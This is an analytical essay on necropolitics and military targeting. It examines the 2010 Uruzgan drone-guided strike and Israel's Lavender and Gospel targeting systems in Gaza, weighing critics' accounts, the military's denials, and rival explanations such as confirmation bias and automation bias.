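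Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* covers the second half of the night. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator, who aimed the drone's camera, didn't believe it, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call children than rifles. The pilot described them to the controller over the radio as "possible children". Almost two hours later the controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, without consulting the screeners, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners then changed their count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous".

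Critics say that the crew relabelled children as adolescents and then as "military-age males", the military's term for men old enough to fight. The file supports the first claim, though the screeners eventually accepted the change. The second change resulted less from any single message than from how the controller understood the category. He later told investigators that it could include boys of 13.

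The screeners reported a possible rifle, but when the camera showed no weapons, the crew assumed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. The sensor operator decided that a warm spot in the back of a truck was "all their guns". When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, as devout Muslims do, the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

Then two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The lead screener wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", meaning coalition troops. The pilot never passed this on. The convoy had been about 5.5 kilometers from Khod when the military first spotted it and was about 15 kilometers away when the attack came. When an investigator later asked the controller whether the people in the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he said they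 could have "travelled north".

At the Special Forces operations center in Kandahar, a military lawyer saw no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He advised a show of force, and the officers there agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The ground force commander did not know about this plan. He believed the Taliban were encircling his men and cleared two army helicopters to attack.

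Estimates of the number killed range from 15 to 23, all civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, and the army paid $5,000 in compensation for each of 23 deaths. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

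### What the army's inquiry found

Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation. His team blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reports and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also blamed the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyze the situation properly, and found that the ground force commander had no clear idea who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Gregory reports that one investigator counted 19 passages in the cockpit transcript where the crew seemed set on confirming a good target, and 13 where it altered the screeners' assessments to fit. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The Army had no power to discipline the Air Force crew, so he asked the Air Force to investigate the crew itself.

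The army's condemnation of the crew seems to count against Allinson, because if the crew broke the military's rules, the strike is not evidence of the logic of those rules. But McHale also recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male", because it "implies that all adult males are combatants". Special Forces officers objected, and McChrystal sided with McHale. McHale's recommendation is better evidence for Allinson than anything the crew said in the cockpit, because his team had no interest in theories of necropolitics and still found a rule for sorting people in the military's ordinary vocabulary. The journalist Nick Turse reported in 2013 that the term was still in use.

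Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the same strike to question whether fewer violations of the law of war would be enough to protect civilians. The usual argument for compliance treats civilian deaths from a lawful attack as regrettable but acceptable. The crew's conversation gives some support to Holder's doubt. While they waited, they discussed whether possible children and "human shields" would affect the rules of engagement. The sensor operator suggested that if the convoy opened fire, the enemy would be responsible for any civilian deaths. The crew considered the law mostly to work out when the attack could go ahead.

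### Racial logic or confirmation bias?

A simpler explanation is that the crew showed confirmation bias. They thought early on that the convoy was hostile and fitted everything afterward to that belief. This is what Arkin meant by scenario fulfillment, and it explains why the crew counted hidden weapons, missing weapons and a turn away from the village all as signs of an attack.

The suspicion also had some ordinary grounds. The Americans had intercepted Taliban radio traffic about gathering for a fight. The Afghan soldiers at Khod told them that nobody drove down from there at night with headlights on, and that they had seen such vehicles bring reinforcements before. Some of the suspicion therefore came from Afghans, which makes it harder to explain by race. Gregory argues that others had built up the picture of a threat before the crew joined in and made it worse.

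But confirmation bias doesn't explain why the crew treated some facts as suspicious in the first place. Dawn prayer is evidence of an attack only to someone who already associates Muslim practice with the enemy. The controller thought anyone who owned a vehicle in such a poor area was probably Taliban or had Taliban support. These beliefs were about a whole population, and people in the convoy could do little to disprove them.

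Allinson's argument suggests that bias explains how a crew holds on to a belief, while necropolitics concerns who has to prove that they are harmless. The pilot told McHale's team that continuing to treat the convoy as a possible flanking attack was "the most conservative call". An investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean holding fire, but the pilot meant keeping the Americans on the ground safe. When nobody knew who was in the vehicles, the passengers bore the risk of a mistake. This is close to Mbembe's logic of survival, even though the pilot was thousands of miles from any danger.

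Still, soldiers in most wars would rather risk strangers' lives than their comrades'. To show that the preference was racial, we would need to know how the same crews treated equally ambiguous groups whom they didn't think of as Afghan men. The Uruzgan file has no such comparison, so I would neither call the strike racist in the everyday sense nor clear it on this evidence. The file does support the narrower conclusion that assumptions about Afghan men lowered the amount of evidence the crew needed.

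### Gender and the limits of the camera

Lauren Wilcox's "Embodying Algorithmic War" (2017), in the journal *Security Dialogue*, also uses the Uruzgan strike and draws on necropolitics, but adds gender to the explanation. Wilcox rejects the idea that drones reduce war to data and screens, with no role for bodies. In Wilcox's account, the software, the video and the crew's feelings help turn the people on the ground into bodies of a certain race and sex, which makes it easier to kill them.

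The term "military-age male" fits this well, since it specifies sex and age but not race. The military sorted the passengers largely by sex, and did it badly. A woman who survived remembered that both men and women got out of the cars at the prayer stop, in view of the drone. More than an hour later, the screeners, who were the analysts most careful about children, still counted 21 military-age males, two possible children and no women.

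Wilcox's addition of gender makes Allinson's rule more exact. The place and the population determined who came under suspicion, and sex and age then determined which of them a crew could call a target. Gender can't replace race in the explanation, because the military watched the men of a particular country, in a district it already regarded as hostile, and didn't treat men everywhere as likely combatants.

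### How far one strike can go

The larger weakness is that so much of the literature depends on this strike. Chamayou opens his book with the cockpit transcript, and Cockburn, Allinson and Wilcox all discuss the same night. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied a different attack. Critics chose the case because it went terribly wrong and the military released an unusually full record, neither of which makes it typical.

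In another strike, near Kunduz in September 2009, two American fighter pilots saw a crowd around two hijacked fuel tankers and proposed a show of force to scatter it. A German commander overruled them, and the bombing killed at least 60 civilians by the lower estimates. These pilots were reluctant to bomb, whereas the Uruzgan crew was eager, so no single logic dictated how aircrews behaved. But their reluctance did not prevent the deaths, which fits Allinson's view that the problem lies deeper than a crew's attitudes.

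Commanders could also change how readily their forces killed. McChrystal tightened the rules on air strikes in July 2009, and over the next twelve months civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28 percent, according to research that Gregory cites. In 2011 a later commander, General John Allen, told his officers to presume that every Afghan was a civilian "unless otherwise apparent". If an order can reverse the presumption that Afghans are combatants, that presumption isn't built into drone warfare. But the order also suggests that Allen's forces had not always presumed Afghans were civilians.

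The best-known case in the study of drones was, oddly, a helicopter attack. The Predator guided the operation, but the ground commander sent the two helicopters to destroy the convoy. In *Drone geographies*, Gregory argues that critics have fixated on the drone itself and neglected the wider military system around it. Amir's *Drones, Bodies, Necropolitics* similarly stresses the continuity between drones and older forms of air power. In Afghanistan, drones released only about 5 to 6 percent of the coalition's bombs and missiles each year from 2009 to 2011.

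One analysis of military data from 2010–11 found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft. This weakens the claim that watching targets for longer makes strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show why drone strikes did worse, since drones and jets may have attacked different kinds of targets. Before the Uruzgan strike, hours of video gave the crew more time to find reasons to attack, and the screeners' doubts never reached the man who ordered it.

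## Algorithms that select targets

Mbembe's longest discussion of computers is in "Viscerality", the fourth chapter of his 2019 book (pp. 93–116). He argues that prediction and statistical analysis increasingly "treat matter and life itself as finite and computable objects" (p. 96). His main example is migration, where databases, biometric checks, drones and sensors are turning the border from a line on the ground into something "mobile, portable, and omnipresent" (p. 101). He uses "borderization" for the way powerful states make some spaces impassable for certain classes of people (p. 99). He counts both the drowning of migrants and the bombing of the places they flee as part of this (pp. 99–100).

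Mbembe comes closest to discussing targeting on page 109, where he draws on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. He describes how algorithms search metadata, such as records of who called whom, for patterns and anomalies and for help in "recognizing an enemy". The enemy, he writes, "is constructed as a reality via statistics, modeling, and mathematics". He doesn't describe anyone killing this enemy, and the passage soon turns to markets and the future of democracy. Later writers applied his idea of a calculated enemy to the choice of targets.

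### How Lavender and the Gospel work

A targeting decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The best-known examples are two Israeli programs, Lavender, which rates people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. Most public knowledge of them comes from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on interviews with seven current and former intelligence personnel to describe the Gospel. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, which followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel.

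Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers fed it the records of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software finds features that these records share and searches for them in everyone else's. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features for a similar "target machine", such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a target.

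Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the program uses "positive unlabeled learning", a method that a Unit 8200 officer described in a 2023 lecture on this program or a closely related one. The developers label only the people the military already suspects. Everyone else is unlabeled, meaning nobody has confirmed them as militants or civilians. The training data therefore can't show how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant, and someone has to check its results by hand.

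According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the program. At its peak, Lavender flagged about 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, around 3,700 of them were flagged by mistake.

The true number may well have been higher. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, which brought in people who looked less like known militants. "Affiliated" is also ambiguous, since Abraham writes in one place that the check was for affiliation with Hamas and in another that it was for membership in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data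 included civil defense workers, which would make the program more likely to flag other civil defense workers.

Before the war, an officer had to gather evidence that a man was a senior commander and find out where he lived and when he was at home. For Lavender's junior targets, one source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The drone analysts in Uruzgan had also sorted people by sex, but they spent hours watching them.

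Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The army usually bombed them there at night, with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. It preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because, one officer said, nobody wants to "waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It several times authorized the killing of more than 100 civilians for a senior commander.

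Less is known about how the Gospel works. It recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets and, reportedly, "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings that the army bombs partly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The target file for each home gives the number of civilians likely to die. If the general order is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may carry out any strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer.

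Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said "the machine" produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. The pace of bombing rose too. By the army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or nearly 430 a day. +972 Magazine's figures for earlier wars work out to about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 in 2014.

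### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible to be attacked. Its rules require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm case by case. It also said that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

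The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a program "for finding new terrorists" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Much of the rest of the statement is about what the rules require, while Abraham's sources described what officers did, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible for a similar reason. It argues that the legal and ethical issue is whether anyone properly vets the results after the software has had "a first look".

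Abraham's sources are anonymous, and he is a committed critic of the war, which he calls a genocide in the +972 Magazine interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He says there that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, but he had two for the figure of 15 or 20 civilians when he published it. He adds that the New York Times later confirmed a limit of 20. Still, his general account is believable, partly because some of the officers who confirmed it also defended the system and had no obvious reason to make it look worse.

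### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Lavender produces a score but can't attack anyone. People choose the threshold, approve the strike, select the bomb and fly the plane, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, agrees that the Israeli programs fall outside the definition. A ban limited to such weapons would not cover Lavender or the Gospel.

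Human Rights Watch nevertheless sees similar dangers. Officers can't trace how the software arrived at a score, and people tend to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). Abraham's sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's result more or less as an order, without looking at the raw intelligence. An officer who does this still approves the strike but has little chance of catching a mistake. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what carries out the attack, regardless of how carefully anyone considered it first.

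### The case for precision

The military says the Gospel helps it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The argument is reasonable in principle, because software can compare far more records than analysts could read and doesn't get angry. A senior officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Arkin hoped for similar benefits from robots.

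Lavender's 10 percent error rate doesn't show whether it identifies militants better or worse than people do, because neither the army nor its critics have published an error rate for analysts doing the same work by hand. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel's use of the tools "has been more about speed than accuracy". It also warns that outsiders can't fully check reports about the systems without access to them.

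There is better evidence about who dies in the strikes. Correctly identifying a militant doesn't protect the people who live with him. If the army accepts 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant, a strike can kill the man Lavender chose and 15 civilians with him. Civilians made up most of the dead in such strikes even before Israel set up its AI-based target center in 2019. After the 2014 war, an Associated Press investigation found that about 89 percent of the people killed in air strikes on family homes were unarmed residents. The decision to bomb people at home probably affects the share of civilians among the dead more than the method of choosing whose home to bomb does.

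The army's estimates of how many civilians are present also depend on doubtful data. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used mobile phone signals to judge how many residents had left each one. But Israel had cut the electricity supply and bombing had damaged the telephone network, so a block could look empty while people with dead phones were still in it. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data online that appears to come from this system and that the military had apparently posted by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The army was therefore using a census, which in Foucault's account of biopower helps a state look after people, to help estimate how many people it would kill.

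The Israeli army did not always claim to put precision first. +972 Magazine quotes the army spokesman Daniel Hagari as saying on October 9, 2023, that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

### The algorithmic death-world

The most direct application of Mbembe to these programs is *Algorithmic Death-World* (2026), an article in the journal *Public Humanities* by Sarah Fathallah, who researches AI, prisons and policing. It adapts Mbembe's idea of the death-world to a population that supplies data both by living and by dying. The article argues that Palestinians' calls, movements and faces provide the constantly updated data that targeting programs need, and that their deaths provide data for improving the programs and selling them abroad as "battle-tested". Fathallah starts from the sociologist Andy Clarno's argument that Israel needs Palestinian labor less than it used to, and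 adds that Israel now also uses Palestinians as test subjects.

The first half of this argument is well supported, since Lavender can't score people without records of their lives. Fathallah's earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Orchestration of Palestinian Life and Death* (2025), gives further examples. Israel trained a language model on 100 billion words of Arabic from intercepted private conversations, and put facial recognition cameras on the routes it told people in Gaza to flee along.

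The evidence that deaths improve the programs is weaker. Fathallah's best example is the Spice 250, a bomb with automatic target recognition, whose manufacturer says it can learn from "data extracted from earlier launches". That would improve how the bomb recognizes its target, which is a different task from deciding who is a militant. Fathallah also mentions that officers lowered Lavender's threshold after running out of targets, but they did so because commanders wanted more people to attack. Nothing in the report suggests that the program had learned from the deaths. The companies that advertise better precision after use in Gaza are stronger evidence for the commercial part of the argument, that the occupation serves as a laboratory.

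Fathallah also changes Mbembe's concept more than the borrowed name suggests. In "Viscerality" Mbembe presents Gaza as the model of how rulers treat people whose existence "does not seem to be necessary for our reproduction" (p. 97). In Fathallah's account, Palestinians are useful as sources of data to the power that kills them, which makes them more like the slaves on Mbembe's plantation, whose work the master needed. The comparison is limited, because a planter who killed a slave lost a worker, while Israel loses little by killing one of two million sources of data. Fathallah gives no case in which Israel spared anyone to keep collecting their data.

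### Explanations that do not depend on necropolitics

Other scholars explain the same kind of killing in ways that don't depend on Mbembe's concept. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects that an army can produce targets faster without getting any better at knowing who or what is a legitimate one. The Gospel's record fits this objection well. A source from the army's target center told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate", an incentive that tends to increase the number.

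Anthony Downey, who writes on visual culture and warfare, argued in 2025 that AI serves as an alibi for political choices. He also calls the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to keep control of the machine, a "convenient fallacy". The claims can both be true if the people making the choices are not the people who have lost control. The officer with 20 seconds per name has little control, but the commanders who allowed 15 civilian deaths per target have a great deal, and they can use the software as an excuse.

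Several experts in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* take a similar view. The technology journalist Brian Merchant says in the article that AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent". Fathallah, too, warns that blaming only AI would hide the institutions and ideologies behind the killing.

*Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) draws on the Marxist idea of abstraction to explain how the United States has used metadata and location-tracking algorithms. Marx argued that a market treats very different kinds of work as amounts of the same thing. Data collection similarly turns people's friendships, journeys and phone calls into entries that a computer can compare. Fitzgerald connects state killing with a wider economy that makes more and more of life "productive" by capturing it as data.

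This explains where the data and the techniques come from, which Mbembe leaves vague. Israeli troops, for example, have reportedly used Google's photo recognition software to identify people in Gaza. But companies also collect data on Israelis and Americans, and neither government bombs its own citizens' homes when their scores are high. Explaining why the same sort of data leads to advertisements for one population and air strikes for another requires both an economic account and something like racism in Foucault's sense.

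### Who is sovereign

In Gaza, people rather than algorithms held most of what Mbembe calls sovereignty. Commanders made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, allowed the army to bomb members at home, and decided how many neighbors could be killed with them. They also decided whose data went into Lavender, which rated only residents of Gaza. The main division between populations was therefore made before the system calculated anything, much as Allinson argued that a sorting rule exists before the machine that applies it.

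Lavender gave the army the ability to carry out such a policy. One senior officer told Abraham that the army hadn't known who the junior operatives were, because it didn't routinely track them before the war. An order to kill them all would have had little effect without some way to find the names and addresses of tens of thousands of people. The scores also made it easy to change who counted as a target. A colonial official who wanted to treat more people as enemies had to justify the change or at least announce it, whereas an officer using Lavender could lower the threshold score, and more people might become targets that same day without having done anything new.

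Even if the officers approved every target Lavender generated, as critics say, it would not make sense to call the program sovereign. People set its threshold, chose its purpose and could switch it off, and for the first two weeks of the war the army used it only as an auxiliary tool. The intelligence officers who used to examine each case lost the kind of discretion that a local commander has in a siege as Mbembe describes it. That discretion moved to whoever set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths.

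Commanders chose the rule for selecting targets, but nobody may have known why it picked out a particular man. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source told Abraham. Mbembe's planter and his besieging officer may kill on a whim, but they know whom they are killing. An army that accepts a 10 percent error rate has agreed in advance to kill some people it has no reason to kill, without knowing which ones they are. That is still a decision about who must die, but Mbembe's account of sovereignty, which he built on masters and conquerors, barely addresses decisions made in bulk.

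The American bombing of Iran in 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility after a strike. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and rank targets, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports attribute this to outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

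Old intelligence could have misled a human planner just as easily. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and a planner with more time might have noticed that the building was a school.
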